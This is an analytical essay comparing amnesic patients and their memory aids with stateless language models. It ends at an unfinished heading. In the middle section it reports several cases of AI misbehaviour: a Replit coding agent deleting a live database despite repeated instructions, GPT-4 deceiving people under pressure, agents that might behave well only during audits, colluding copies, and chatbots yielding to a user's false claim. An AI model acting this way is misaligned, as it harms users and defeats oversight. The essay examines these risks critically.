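# Human amnesia and external memory aids as an analogy for stateless AI

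## What amnesia removes and what a stateless language model lacks

Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new memories after a brain injury or illness. A person with a severe case can hold a conversation, or get a normal score on an intelligence test, and a little later have no idea that it happened. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a limitation that looks similar. A model begins each session with nothing from the previous one unless someone supplies the earlier text again. People who argue about AI have compared models to these patients, often to ask whether a system that can't remember earlier sessions could work towards a future goal. How well the comparison holds depends on the details, because amnesia leaves much of a person's memory intact, and a language model also has a good deal of something like memory.

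### The kinds of memory

"Memory" covers several abilities, and brain damage can impair some while sparing others. Short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, such as a phone number between hearing it and dialling it. Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own life, such as a friend's wedding. Semantic memory is memory of facts without any recollection of learning them. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but could not say when they found out, and they know many facts about themselves in the same way. Procedural memory consists of skills and habits, such as riding a bicycle, that people can perform without conscious recollection.

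Researchers group episodic and semantic memory as declarative memory because a person can bring both to mind and state them. Squire and Wixted (2011), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.*, add that a declarative memory is either true or false. A cyclist's sense of balance is a disposition to move in certain ways, so it can't be true or false.

Types of amnesia also differ in whether they affect memories from before or after the onset. A woman who develops anterograde amnesia from an illness in March won't recognise a neighbour who moves in during April, however often they meet. If she also has retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the illness, she may be unable to recall the job she started the previous autumn.

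### What damage to the medial temporal lobes takes and leaves

The medial temporal lobes are the inner parts of the brain's temporal lobes, one on each side of the head. They contain the hippocampus and several strips of cortex next to it. Surgery, encephalitis (inflammation of the brain), lack of oxygen and head injury can all damage them. Damage to both sides usually impairs the ability to form new episodic and semantic memories and spares short-term and procedural memory. Squire and Wixted report that damage to the hippocampus alone causes a moderate impairment, and that further damage to the neighbouring cortex makes it far worse.

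Scholarpedia's *Amnesia* describes a standard test of memory loss. An examiner reads out a short prose passage of 21 segments and asks the patient to recall it immediately, then again after 12 minutes. Patients with amnesia do well on the immediate recall but usually remember nothing after 12 minutes.

Short-term memory lets these patients pass for normal in conversation, but its capacity is sharply limited. Squire and Wixted recount a 1966 experiment in which Drachman and Arbit read out strings of digits, repeated each string until the listener got it right, and then moved to a string one digit longer. Healthy volunteers made their first errors at eight digits but with repetition worked their way up to 20. H.M., a patient who had lost much of both medial temporal lobes to surgery, managed six digits on his first try but never seven, even after 25 repetitions of the same string. The healthy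 volunteers could store the extra digits in long-term memory, and he could not. Elapsed time mattered much less than the number of digits. He once held a three-digit number for 15 minutes by rehearsing it continuously, but when something diverted his attention, he forgot both the number and the whole event.

For procedural memory, Scholarpedia cites an experiment by Reber and Squire in which four positions lit up one at a time and participants pressed the matching key as fast as possible. The lights followed a sequence that participants weren't told about. Amnesic patients got faster with practice, as healthy participants did. Both groups slowed down when the sequence changed, so the patients had learned the sequence and not just how to press keys faster, though they could report little or nothing about it.

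Squire and Wixted favour the view that the brain of an amnesic patient fails to store new events, rather than storing them where the patient can't reach them. Their evidence comes from people whose amnesia passes, for instance after electroconvulsive therapy. These people regain the ability to learn, but they don't recover memories of events from the amnesic period. If the brain had stored those events properly at the time, at least some of the memories would probably return later.

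Most patients lose some of their past as well. According to Bauer's textbook chapter *The Three Amnesias*, this loss is often worse for recent events than for very remote ones. Squire and Wixted write that patients whose damage seems to stop at the hippocampus lose a few years, while patients with large medial temporal damage can lose several decades but still remember their early life. The usual explanation is consolidation, in which a new memory depends on the medial temporal lobes at first but over the years the outer cortex comes to support it alone. Some researchers think this happens only for facts, and that memories of personal episodes need the hippocampus for as long as they last. Encephalitis and head injury can cause wider damage and erase childhood memories too. But the typical patient keeps a large stock of knowledge up to some date before the injury, along with memories of the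 last few minutes.

Hannula, Minor and Slabbekoorn (2023) call the declarative account a mainstay of current work but also point to mounting evidence that the medial temporal lobes do more than it allows. Some experimenters, for example, have found that patients fail within seconds when they have to learn which object is where. Squire and Wixted reply that such tasks exceed the capacity of short-term memory. They cite G.P., a patient with damage like H.M.'s, who reproduced the layout of up to three objects on a tabletop as quickly as healthy people did but could not reproduce a layout of four objects even after ten attempts. That drop is so similar to the one at seven digits that I find the reply fairly convincing for this kind of task, though Squire helped build the theory he is defending. The dispute matters little for a comparison with AI, because both sides accept that patients can hold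 a few items in mind and use them.

### How a language model comes to be stateless

A language model takes in text and computes a continuation, one small piece at a time. The continuation depends on the text and on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. During training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its continuations. The developer stops adjusting them before putting the model into use. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey comparing human and machine memory, likens what training leaves in the weights to long-term memory in people. The weights contain nothing about events after the end of the training data, much as the typical amnesia patient's knowledge stops at a certain date.

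When a user types a message, the chatbot's website or app passes it to the model. The message goes into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Liang and colleagues treat this window as the model's working memory, which is closely related to short-term memory. They put the windows of leading models at the scale of millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). However, long inputs take a lot of computation to process, and models tend to neglect material in the middle.

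During a session, the window fills with the user's messages and the model's replies, while the weights stay the same. When the session ends, the application may delete or save the text, but the model is unchanged either way. The next session, called a fresh context, begins with the same weights and a window that contains none of the earlier text. A system is stateless when it keeps nothing from one session to the next except what someone supplies again as input. Liang and colleagues describe language models as stateless by nature, with each run independent of the others. A developer can train the model again, including on old conversations, but that produces a new set of weights, which then stays fixed.

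Even within one chat, the model's tenth reply depends on the ninth only because the ninth's text is part of the input. The computer may store some intermediate results in what engineers call a key-value cache to avoid repeating the arithmetic, but those results are a processed form of the text already in the window.

An application can produce what looks like memory between sessions. Suppose that on Monday a father tells a chatbot that his daughter is allergic to peanuts and asks for packed lunch ideas. The suggestions avoid peanuts because the allergy is in the context window. On Thursday he opens a new session and asks for a biscuit recipe. If the application passes only that request to the model, the input doesn't mention the allergy, and the model may well suggest peanut butter biscuits.

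Now suppose the application saves Monday's text and pastes it above Thursday's request before sending both to the model. The input now includes the allergy, so the recipe comes back without peanuts. The weights are identical in the two versions of Thursday and only the input differs, though to the father the chatbot seems to have remembered. If the application had pasted in a false line saying the daughter was allergic to eggs, the model would most likely have produced a recipe without eggs.

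Real products often paste in a short note or a few relevant passages in place of the full text. Liang and colleagues describe systems that keep large stores of text outside the model, search them for whatever bears on the current request and insert the results into the window. A store of this kind is an external memory aid, meaning anything outside the head that stores or prompts information, and it belongs with the diary, the alarm, the pillbox and the labelled folder. (When a single session outgrows the window, an application can also replace its text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction.)

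### Pursuing a goal within a session and across sessions

Pursuing a goal means choosing actions because they lead to an outcome, and changing them when circumstances change. For example, a commuter takes another street when the road to the station is closed. A clockwork toy rolling towards a door is not pursuing a goal, because it would keep pushing against any box in its way. A language model only produces text, so to pursue a goal beyond a conversation, it needs software that carries out its outputs as actions. A language-model agent is a model that runs in a loop with such software. It might produce a command, receive the result as text, and then produce the next command.

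Patients with amnesia can help test the claim that anything without lasting memories cannot pursue goals. People who make this claim often confuse pursuing a goal within one session with pursuing it across several, which are rather different abilities.

The claim is doubtful even within a single session. H.M. rehearsed his number for 15 minutes to keep it in mind, and continued for as long as his attention held. Squire and Wixted also describe patients with severe memory impairment who can explain how to get around their childhood neighbourhoods, and who find a different route when the examiner rules out the main one. These patients are only describing routes, not walking them, but they are adjusting means to ends, which the clockwork toy cannot do. The evidence on imagining the future is more mixed. In one study patients with hippocampal damage imagined future events successfully, but in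 another, on a similar task, they did worse than healthy people. The case of a language model is simpler. Its context window can hold both the instruction and the record of every step so far, so statelessness has no effect until the session ends.

Pursuing an aim across sessions also requires something to bring back the aim and something to show how much of the work is done. Someone repainting a house over a summer needs both each morning. In most people memory provides them, but a list on the kitchen table, the half-painted wall, or a husband who mentions it at breakfast could too. The aim might even come back unprompted if the painter is the sort of person who sees a shabby house and wants to paint it. So a patient or a model might be unable to pursue an aim across sessions without any of these, but able to do so with a notebook. Liang and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents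 between memory that lasts within one run at a task and memory that persists across runs.

"Keeps no memories" is also imprecise. The patients keep their language, their old skills and usually their childhood memories, and they acquire new habits. A model keeps everything that training put into its weights. Both lack a lasting record of recent events, so the most useful test of the claim is whether something that forms no such record can still carry a goal from one session into the next.

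Amnesic patients are imperfect test cases for this. Bauer points out that some also have damage that affects executive skills, roughly the ability to plan and stay on task. When such a patient abandons a long task, memory loss may not be the reason, so a failure is stronger evidence about the effects of memory loss when the patient's other mental abilities are intact. Successes need checking too, since a patient who completes a long project may have a relative who remembers things for them.

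## How the comparison has been used in arguments about AI

Most people who compare language models with amnesic patients do so to describe a handicap, and they disagree about how far notes can make up for it. A smaller group worries about what agents will do once developers remove the handicap. Both groups say little about particular patients and usually refer to the film *Memento* (2000), whose amnesic hero relies on notes, photographs and tattoos.

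### Notes for a forgetful machine

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, the computer scientist Boaz Barak made the comparison in *Memento and Large Language Models*. The model behind ChatGPT could then handle fewer than 2,000 words at a time, and its training data ended in 2021. When Barak asked it for a poem about the 2022 World Cup final in Qatar, it wrote about a winner without naming the team. He then found the match's Wikipedia page, had ChatGPT summarise it, and pasted the summary, which he called a "memento", above the same request. In the new poem, Argentina won on penalties and Kylian Mbappé scored a hat-trick for France.

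Barak also asked ChatGPT to prove that there are only finitely many prime numbers, which is false, and it gave a bad argument. He told it to list the questions that its answer was supposed to settle, typed those questions into Google, and had ChatGPT summarise the top results. When he placed the summaries above the original request, ChatGPT replied that no such proof was possible and mentioned Euclid. Barak thought this gave models one large advantage over the film's hero, because a model's first answer can reveal which notes it needed, and it can then answer again using those notes. He added that, according to the theory of computation, a small context window does not fundamentally prevent long calculations.

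The poem is a fair parallel with amnesia, since the match took place after training ended. The proof is a worse parallel because Euclid's theorem is over 2,000 years old and must appear many times in the training data, so the mistake had some cause other than an inability to take in recent events. Barak also did all the searching and pasting himself, much as a patient's wife might write his notes and hand them to him at the right moment. His examples are good evidence that a model can use a note, but they don't show whether it would write a useful one, or look for it later, without help.

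Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, applied the comparison to the workplace in his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He described a new colleague who gradually learns how an organisation works, going home each night to sleep and consolidate the day's experience. Language models don't learn this way. He recommended *Memento* and the comedy *50 First Dates*, and described the protagonists of both as people with fixed weights whose context windows are wiped every morning, which makes it hard to hold a job or a relationship.

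*Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) reprints posts in which Karpathy proposed a remedy. He thinks that a lot of human learning is more like writing oneself a note than changing weights. Someone who has struggled with a problem remembers, fairly explicitly, what to try the next time a similar one comes up. Karpathy suggested that a model could write and revise such advice for itself, in the text that an application places before every session. Models were like the man in *Memento*, he wrote, "except we haven't given them their scratchpad yet". He regarded ChatGPT's memory feature as a crude first attempt and left several questions open, including how knowledge might later move from the notes into the weights. In a later interview, which Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Karpathy listed the lack of continual learning among faults that he expected to take about a decade to fix.

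In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd (2025) predicted that developers would build AI agents able to learn on the job, because such agents would have a large economic advantage. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and alignment is the match between an AI system's aims and the aims its developers intended.) To support this, he imagined a knowledgeable, skilled person with severe anterograde amnesia. That person could do simple office tasks by consulting instructions, but almost every task has quirks that workers usually learn as they go. Even someone doing data entry learns which errors recur, and a supervisor needs to warn them only once that people tend to swap two of the fields. For the worker with amnesia, the supervisor would have to foresee each quirk and add it to the instructions. On large projects, the worker would also need to know which parts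 were already finished.

He then argued that memory can change what a system values in practice. A child who already cares about animals may become a vegetarian after finding out where meat comes from. Similarly, an agent trained to be honest and harmless towards people might conclude that some AI systems are people, store that conclusion, and apply the same values very differently from then on. A model that starts every session afresh can drift like this only within a single session.

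Herd's forgetful worker is imaginary, and he cites no patient's employment record. His evidence for drifting values is also thin. It includes chatbots' reported claims to be self-aware and to want to survive, but he had neither read those reports closely nor tried to reproduce them. He also notes that a long session may produce such shifts without any lasting memory. He sensibly proposes giving an agent a simple memory system, running it in a text-based virtual world, and testing whether its beliefs and values change.

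### Chatbots as patients with Korsakoff syndrome

Natangelo (2025), an oncologist at the University of Milan, made the most detailed medical comparison in *The Narrative Continuity Test*. He likened chatbots to patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a chronic memory disorder that usually follows long-standing alcohol misuse and malnutrition. A shortage of thiamine (vitamin B1) damages the mammillary bodies and parts of the thalamus, which belong to the same memory circuit as the hippocampus. Like others with amnesia, these patients can converse but retain little of what happens to them. They also muddle the order of events and may confabulate, filling gaps with plausible stories without realising it. Natangelo saw the same pattern in chatbots, but he compared only how they function, not subjective experience. The syndrome probably suits the analogy because it includes confabulation, since an inability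 to store new events would not by itself explain why a chatbot makes things up.

His test concerns whether a chatbot remains "the same interlocutor" over time. To pass, it would have to:

- keep important facts, in the right order, and bring them up when they matter;
- hold on to its goals;
- notice its own errors and stay corrected;
- keep a stable style and stable positions;
- stay within its declared role.

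Holding on to a goal means keeping a declared objective across topics and sessions until the system completes it or openly revises it. It also means putting accuracy and safety ahead of pleasing the user. Natangelo gave no procedure or pass mark, so nobody can yet run this as an ordinary test.

He nevertheless concluded that stateless models cannot meet these conditions at any scale. He thought saved notes don't help, and called them "theatrical memory" because the application puts old text back into the prompt while nothing in the model marks it as something to keep.

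Several of his own examples fit this diagnosis badly. In one, a chatbot correctly states that vaccines do not cause autism, but three turns later it tells a user who disagrees that they may be right. In another, a user has a hereditary condition that makes certain drugs dangerous. The chatbot makes an unsafe suggestion, the user reminds it of the condition, and it makes a second unsafe suggestion. In both cases the relevant statement is only a few lines earlier, well inside the context window. A patient who contradicted something he had just read would have some problem other than amnesia. Natangelo partly accepts this, since he also blames training that rewards agreeable answers.

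The same doubt applies to an incident Natangelo discusses. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although its user had told it eleven times, in capitals, to leave the live system alone. Natangelo describes the agent as ignoring the instruction, which is different from forgetting it, so a better memory might not have prevented the deletion.

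Natangelo writes that for patients with the syndrome, yesterday slips away "unless others resupply it". This implies that other people can provide at least some of what these patients lack, so he needs a reason to treat resupplied text in a chatbot as mere theatre.

### Whether a language-model agent is one agent

Perrier and Bennett (2025) raised a more philosophical objection in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*. They argued that an observer can credit something with plans and goals only if they can pick it out from its surroundings and recognise it again later. It must remain the same agent during a single run, which they call continuity, and across separate runs, which they call persistence. Its actions and its descriptions of itself must also be reasonably consistent.

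They think language models make all of this doubtful. The models are stateless. They also choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A small change in the prompt's wording can alter the answer a great deal. Everything a model receives from the world and does in it passes through text (strictly, tokens), which can lose or distort information.

According to Perrier and Bennett, adding a memory store does not solve the problem, because the model can still produce an answer that contradicts the stored text. A store can even make the problem worse, because if two agents run on one model and draw on partly overlapping stores, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. Perrier and Bennett suspect that fully solving the problem would make the system more rigid and therefore less versatile.

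They discuss the objection that people and companies change too, and nobody doubts that those are agents. They reply that a person persists however anyone describes them, and a company persists because the law keeps treating it as the same company, whereas a language-model agent's identity depends on the text someone feeds it. In response to the view that only performance matters, they concede that the size of the problem is largely an empirical question and that it may matter little when the stakes are low. They do not object to people using these agents, but they want developers to measure an agent's stability before and after deploying it.

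An amnesic patient would easily meet Perrier and Bennett's conditions. H.M.'s doctors could recognise him from one visit to the next, whether or not he recognised them. Missing memory therefore can't be enough to disqualify something as an agent, so the argument has to rest mostly on the randomness and the sensitivity to wording. A system can also make progress on a goal without anyone settling who is pursuing it. If five sessions of a model read the same plan and each complete a different fifth of it, the work gets done whether they count as one agent or five. Perrier and Bennett make a better, practical point that the third session may misread the plan or contradict the second.

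### Missing memory as a safeguard

Lacking memory may make AI agents safer, even if it also makes them less capable. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) describes what could go wrong if agents keep records of the events they take part in. An agent can tell a simple lie without memory, but to deceive people throughout a plan with many stages, it has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told them. An agent with memory could also learn when safety audits usually happen and behave well only then. A household robot might pass on what it saw in the home to a company or a government.

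Memories can mislead an agent too. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. Later, when someone asks it to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's flat because it missed that the owner had asked permission first.

Experimental support for the worry about deception is limited. DeChant cites a study in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation. It deceived people about three times as often with a scratchpad to reason on as without one. DeChant counts the scratchpad as a crude form of memory, but it held reasoning about the current task, so the result is better evidence about the effects of having space to reason than about those of remembering earlier events.

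DeChant argues that records would let people check what an agent has done and could also give them a means of control. An agent with internet access can look up almost any fact about the world, but its own history isn't published anywhere, so that is the easiest information to keep from it. DeChant therefore recommends that developers keep memory but design it so that people can read, add to, delete and detach memories from the rest of the system, and the agent cannot alter them. That last rule is hard to combine with Karpathy's proposal, in which the model keeps revising its own notes. Those notes would contain general strategies rather than a record of events, but a model that can rewrite its strategies can also remove an inconvenient lesson.

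Two well-known proposals for safe AI do not start from statelessness as a design rule. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes one of them, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting in the world. According to the paper, it would have no situational awareness and "no persistent goals". The condition about goals concerns what the system would aim at, so a system with a vast memory could still meet it.

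Bengio and his co-authors' account of how goals arise also counts against relying on forgetfulness. They describe an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Training had instilled the wrong goal, and the agent didn't need to remember any earlier game to pursue it. They also warn that several copies of one AI may collude because they share the same goals by construction. Wiping each copy's record of recent events would leave those goals in place. Memory might matter more to their point that any plan to take control from humanity would probably be complex and take a long time, but they were discussing the ability to plan far ahead and did not propose amnesia as the remedy.

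Eric Drexler has long argued that advanced AI need not behave like a creature with wants. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) starts from the fact that every intelligence people have known came from biological evolution. This has shaped their intuitions about intelligence in general, but AI has a different origin. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses his earlier model, Comprehensive AI Services, in which advanced AI need not take the form of an agent by default, though there are pressures in that direction. DeChant and Herd come closer than Drexler does to treating forgetfulness itself as a protection, since both warn of new dangers that would arrive with memory.

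### Three claims about memory and goals

None of these writers argues that a system without memory cannot have goals at all, though saying that it can't pursue goals could mean that. Perrier and Bennett come nearest, because they treat continuity and persistence as preconditions of agency, but they accept that agency comes in degrees, and statelessness is only one of their four criticisms. Drexler's title resembles the claim, but he starts from how AI comes about. The agent that ran past the coin is a fair counterexample to the claim that a system without memory cannot have goals.

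A narrower claim is that a stateless system cannot pursue a goal from one session to the next. Natangelo makes a strong form of this claim, since he does not count saved notes as memory. DeChant makes a similar claim about one kind of goal, writing that complex deception would be "difficult or impossible" without some kind of episodic memory. But DeChant's idea of memory is broader than Natangelo's, and counts agents that consult written records of their own actions as having memory. Barak rejects the narrower claim, at least in principle, because he thinks a system can break a long task into pieces and pass notes between them.

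The mildest claim is that a system without memory pursues goals less well. Herd, Karpathy and DeChant all hold this view, and DeChant expects episodic memory to improve planning and problem solving.

The argument over goals that span several sessions depends heavily on whether notes count as part of the system pursuing those goals. Excluding notes seems too strict, because a healthy builder who works from drawings is still the one building the house. If notes count, a single patient who uses them to finish a long project is enough to refute the claim that memory loss makes such projects impossible. Even many such successes might not refute the claim that memory loss makes people worse at these projects, since a patient may take longer, make more mistakes, or need more help than a healthy person.

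## J.C. and Angie: lives organised by notes

Two patients may be good examples of people with amnesia who finish long projects by relying on notes. J.C. became amnesic as a 20-year-old university student and spent the next decade developing a system of memory aids. Angie (a pseudonym) was a 29-year-old special education teacher when a car crash left her amnesic. She later managed projects for an educational testing company, though she couldn't say what the projects were.

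### J.C.'s ten years of adjustments

J.C.'s amnesia began when an aneurysm, a weak, bulging section of artery wall, burst on the left side of his brain. When he entered rehabilitation, he reportedly could not remember anything from one minute to the next.

He has an unusually pure case of anterograde amnesia. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* (Dienes, Baddeley and Jansari, 2012) reports that a brain scan showed damage only in the area of the hippocampus. On the Wechsler Memory Scale, a standard set of memory tests, he scored 8 for immediate recall, which is normal, and 0 for recall after a delay. He also did very badly on the Rivermead Behavioural Memory Test, which imitates everyday demands on memory, and at redrawing a complicated figure he had seen earlier. But he had normal memories of his childhood and his early adult life up to the haemorrhage.

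Dienes and his co-authors worked with J.C. when he was 42, more than 20 years after the haemorrhage, and describe him as densely amnesic. So if he was coping better by then than he had at 20, it was probably not because his memory had improved.

*Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997) traces how J.C.'s system of aids developed. J.C. and his two co-authors compiled the history from notes that he, his aunt and his clinical psychologist had kept over ten years. Most people could roughly recall how they came to organise their lives, but J.C. could not, so the history depended on notes made at the time.

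Three sets of notes are better than one, since an aunt may see failures that her nephew forgets and a psychologist never witnesses. But all three people presumably wanted the system to succeed, and a history of one patient can't show how he would have managed without it. The psychologists who followed him credited him with compensating for many, though not all, of his problems, and noted that he was still refining the system.

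Refining the system of aids over ten years was itself a long-term project. To fix a fault in a diary, someone has to notice that the diary failed and remember the failure until they have changed how they use it. A person with J.C.'s memory can do this alone only if he makes the change immediately or writes the failure down. J.C. also had two people who could remember last month's mistakes for him. His case is therefore good evidence that a patient can take part in a project lasting years, but weaker evidence that he could have run it alone.

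### Angie's injury and her second career

Angie's IQ and memory scores are even further apart than J.C.'s. *Successful life outcome and management of real-world memory demands* (Duff, Wszalek and colleagues, 2008) reports that, at 50, she had an IQ of 126 and a General Memory Index of 49. Both scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Her IQ is higher than about 95% of people's, but only about one person in 3,000 would have a memory score as low as hers.

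*Forgotten, but Not Gone*, an excerpt from Lemonick's book about another amnesic patient, gives a fuller account of her life. Much of it came from Neal Cohen, a neuroscientist who studied Angie and is one of Duff's co-authors. According to Lemonick, Angie had a bad reaction to a flu shot and went into anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction, while driving, and her car hit a telephone pole. Duff and colleagues attribute her amnesia to a closed head injury, one that does not break through the skull, in 1985. The two accounts are consistent, since the crash explains the injury. Her age also fits, because someone who was 29 in 1985 would have turned 50 shortly before the paper came out.

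Lemonick's comparison of Angie's brain damage with H.M.'s needs more caution. A surgeon removed a specific part of H.M.'s brain, whereas a car crash can damage several areas, and anaphylactic shock can also starve the brain of oxygen. Lemonick describes the artist Lonni Sue Johnson, the main subject of his book, as more densely amnesic than Angie. Still, Angie's memory index of 49 leaves little doubt that her impairment was severe.

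She had no access to treatment and eventually lost her friends, her fiancé and her job. Over time, she moved to a new town, went back to graduate school and married a man with three children, whom she helped to raise. She made several close friends and got the job at the testing company, which Lemonick says she did successfully.

Lemonick reports in the same article that patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes have terrible difficulty with open-ended problems, such as how to get a new job or make friends in a new neighbourhood, because people solve such problems partly by drawing on memories of similar situations. Yet Angie did both, so the difficulty is evidently not absolute. Her general intelligence may have made up for some of what she lacked, and she may have needed many more attempts than other people do.

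At work she knew her role only in outline. If someone asked what she did for a living, she would answer, "I manage projects." She could not say what kind of projects, what the job involved, what she earned or what her colleagues were called. She did tell the researchers that one co-worker would stab people in the back, but she had no idea how she had come to think so. (H.M. and another patient, E.P., show more clearly how much a person can learn without recollecting it.)

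Angie kept the missing details on paper. Lemonick describes extensive notes of her thoughts, colour-coded folders and a heavily annotated calendar, with the same information in more than one place. She also hid how much she depended on these aids. In staff meetings she had her subordinates report in turn on their projects, took notes while they talked, and then restated what each had said. Her staff thought this was an open style of leadership that acknowledged their ideas.

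### A working day, taken apart

Suppose Angie has a staff meeting at ten on a Tuesday. The timetable and projects here are invented, but her habits are as Lemonick reports them.

Angie wakes with no memory of Monday, and she first needs a prompt to look at a note. At home she has stuck notes all over the house, so she comes across them without looking for them. At the office the calendar helps only if she opens it, and nobody can remind her to open it without learning more about her condition than she wants them to know.

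Bergquist (2020), a psychologist at the Mayo Clinic, describes a scale of cues that helps explain how Angie manages. The most dependent patients need someone to give them a specific prompt, such as telling them to check the calendar for today's appointment. Others need only a general prompt, such as being asked what they should do next. Patients who have progressed further can stop and think about where the information is likely to be, and the most independent check the calendar automatically. Angie must have been at or near this last stage, because she could not have kept her secret for long if colleagues had needed to prompt her. She can form such a habit without remembering that she practised it.

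Angie reads in her calendar that she has a meeting at ten, with a note of which folder to bring. In the folder she reads that one test is with the printers, that another is short of reading passages, and that a staff member called Paul promised the passages by today. She now knows what she is trying to achieve and roughly how far the work has got. Ten minutes earlier, all she knew about this work was that she manages projects.

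At the meeting Paul says he has 12 of the 15 passages and will have the rest on Friday. Angie writes this down as he speaks, then repeats it to him so he can correct anything she misheard. A manager with an ordinary memory might notice a wrong figure in her notes the next day because she remembered hearing a different one. Angie would probably believe the note, so she needs to catch the error during the meeting. Repeating the report also gives her a moment to finish writing. The MSKTC, an American centre that publishes advice for people with brain injuries, similarly suggests that supervisors with memory problems take notes in meetings to review afterwards and keep checklists of procedures on their desks.

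Now she has to decide what to do about the three missing passages. She may ask another member of staff to help Paul, or tell the printers to expect a delay. She has to make this decision herself, but her reasoning is sound and the relevant facts are in the folder in front of her, so her amnesia hardly matters for the next few minutes.

After the meeting, she has to put Friday's deadline in the calendar and the decision in the folder before anything distracts her. A phone call at 10:45 could make her forget the decision, just as a distraction made H.M. forget his number. Recording things twice gives her some protection, since a deadline missing from the calendar may still be in the folder. But it also makes extra work, and the two copies may not match if she updates only one.

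Angie's staff remember a good deal that she does not, but managers with normal memories also rely on their staff to tell them where a project stands. She is more than a figurehead, because she decides when to ask and what to record, and she devised a meeting that would give her what she needed. Her case is strong evidence that someone with amnesia like hers can do the job. It doesn't show whether she did it as well as a healthy manager with the same intelligence, because Lemonick does not say how often she missed a deadline or repeated a decision.

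### Detours and exhaustion

Angie's methods were of limited use for driving. Through relentless practice she learned to drive from home to the supermarket and back, and from home to the children's schools. She could not combine these routes to drive from the supermarket to a school. Cohen told Lemonick that if Angie met a detour on a familiar route, she had to turn round and drive home.

The patients who could plan detours through their childhood neighbourhoods seem to have done better than Angie, but they learned those streets before their amnesia began, and she moved to her new town after her injury. She had learned each route as a separate habit and probably had no overall picture of the town to connect them.

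Going home was still a reasonable response, because home was the one place from which Angie knew how to reach everywhere else. She could presumably get from the supermarket to the school by going home first. She did adapt to the obstacle, but in a limited and inefficient way. She was much more flexible in a meeting, where she could reason about the facts in front of her, than on the road, where she depended on habit.

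She also talked to members of Cohen's lab about the unrelenting work of keeping up appearances, and they could see that it exhausted her. She eventually took early retirement and stopped taking part in research. Lemonick doesn't quite say that exhaustion caused the retirement, though he plainly means readers to connect them. At least some of the strain came from hiding her condition rather than from the condition itself. If she could have said openly that she had no idea what had happened on Monday, she would still have needed the folders, but she would not have had to pass them off as her leadership style.

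### How well memory aids work for other patients

Angie devised her methods mostly by herself, which few patients can do. Most of the research is on people whom clinicians have taught to use an aid, often for modest purposes such as taking medicine or keeping appointments.

Clinicians turned to aids partly because attempts to restore memory itself have had mixed results. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) reviews research on people with brain injuries and strokes. In one study, some patients learned memory strategies, others practised memory tasks and games, and a third group had no training. Patients in both trained groups said that their memories had improved, but on objective tests only those who had learned strategies did better than the untrained group. Gopi and colleagues also find that patients can learn specific information, such as the names of hospital staff,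 but that this helps little with anything else. Memory aids remain in wide use, but patients need intensive training to use them well.

Baldwin and Powell (2014) point out in *Google Calendar* that a paper diary or list is a passive reminder, so the user has to remember to check it. Electronic aids avoid this problem by alerting the user. The most thoroughly studied is NeuroPage, a pager that beeps or vibrates when the wearer has something to do. Someone else programs the reminders, so the wearer has little to learn. Baldwin and Powell count eight studies of it, including the 2001 trial by Barbara Wilson and colleagues, and in all eight the wearers carried out significantly more of their intended tasks than before. They also needed less prompting from carers. In a later group of 40 users, 17 chose to receive the messages on their mobile phones instead. The most common message was a reminder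 to take medication, as it had been ten years earlier.

In a randomised crossover trial, 12 people with brain injuries used both Google Calendar, which sent text alerts to their phones, and a paper diary. Both aids helped them remember what they had to do, but Google Calendar helped significantly more, and the participants said the timed alerts were its most useful feature. The trial was small, and the participants may have been easier to help than most because all of them had used memory aids before.

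Baldwin and Powell's own study concerned a man they call JA, who did not want any memory aid. JA was 43 and had suffered a severe head injury in an assault. He scored in the lowest 1% on several tests of memory and of executive skills, and his IQ was 73. He missed medical appointments and relied on his family to remember things for him. He accepted that he had a problem but was convinced people would think less of him if they saw him using a diary or sticky notes. The researchers worked out with him and his wife what an acceptable aid would be. It had to be discreet, portable and free, it could not involve handwriting, and its alerts had to include what he was supposed to do. Google Calendar, with text messages to the phone he already had, met every condition.

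For six weeks JA's wife recorded what he forgot, including things he would have forgotten if she had not stepped in. For example, she counted it if he was still in pyjamas ten minutes before a car was due to take him to rehabilitation. She kept the same record for another six weeks while he received alerts about appointments, rehabilitation sessions and visits to the mosque. For comparison, she also noted when he lost his keys, missed social events or failed to pass on messages, which the alerts did not address.

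Baldwin and Powell compared every week in one phase with every week in the other, which makes 36 pairs when each phase lasts six weeks, to measure how far the two phases overlapped. JA forgot less in the three areas that the alerts covered, and two of the three comparison areas did not change. If his memory had been recovering generally, he should have improved in every area, so the alerts probably caused the improvement. But his wife kept the record and presumably knew when the alerts began, which could have influenced what she counted. JA also reported fewer everyday memory problems, but this is weak evidence because patients also felt better after useless drills.

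In JA's study, an alert gave him both the action and the time to do it, so he could get to the mosque on time without working out what to do next. Two group studies that Baldwin and Powell mention are closer to Angie's situation, managing a team. Participants received text messages prompting them to mentally review their rehabilitation goals. The messages did not specify which step to take, yet participants did better at a set task and recalled their goals better. This suggests that being reminded of a goal can help even when the person still has to work out how to achieve it.

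### Training someone to look

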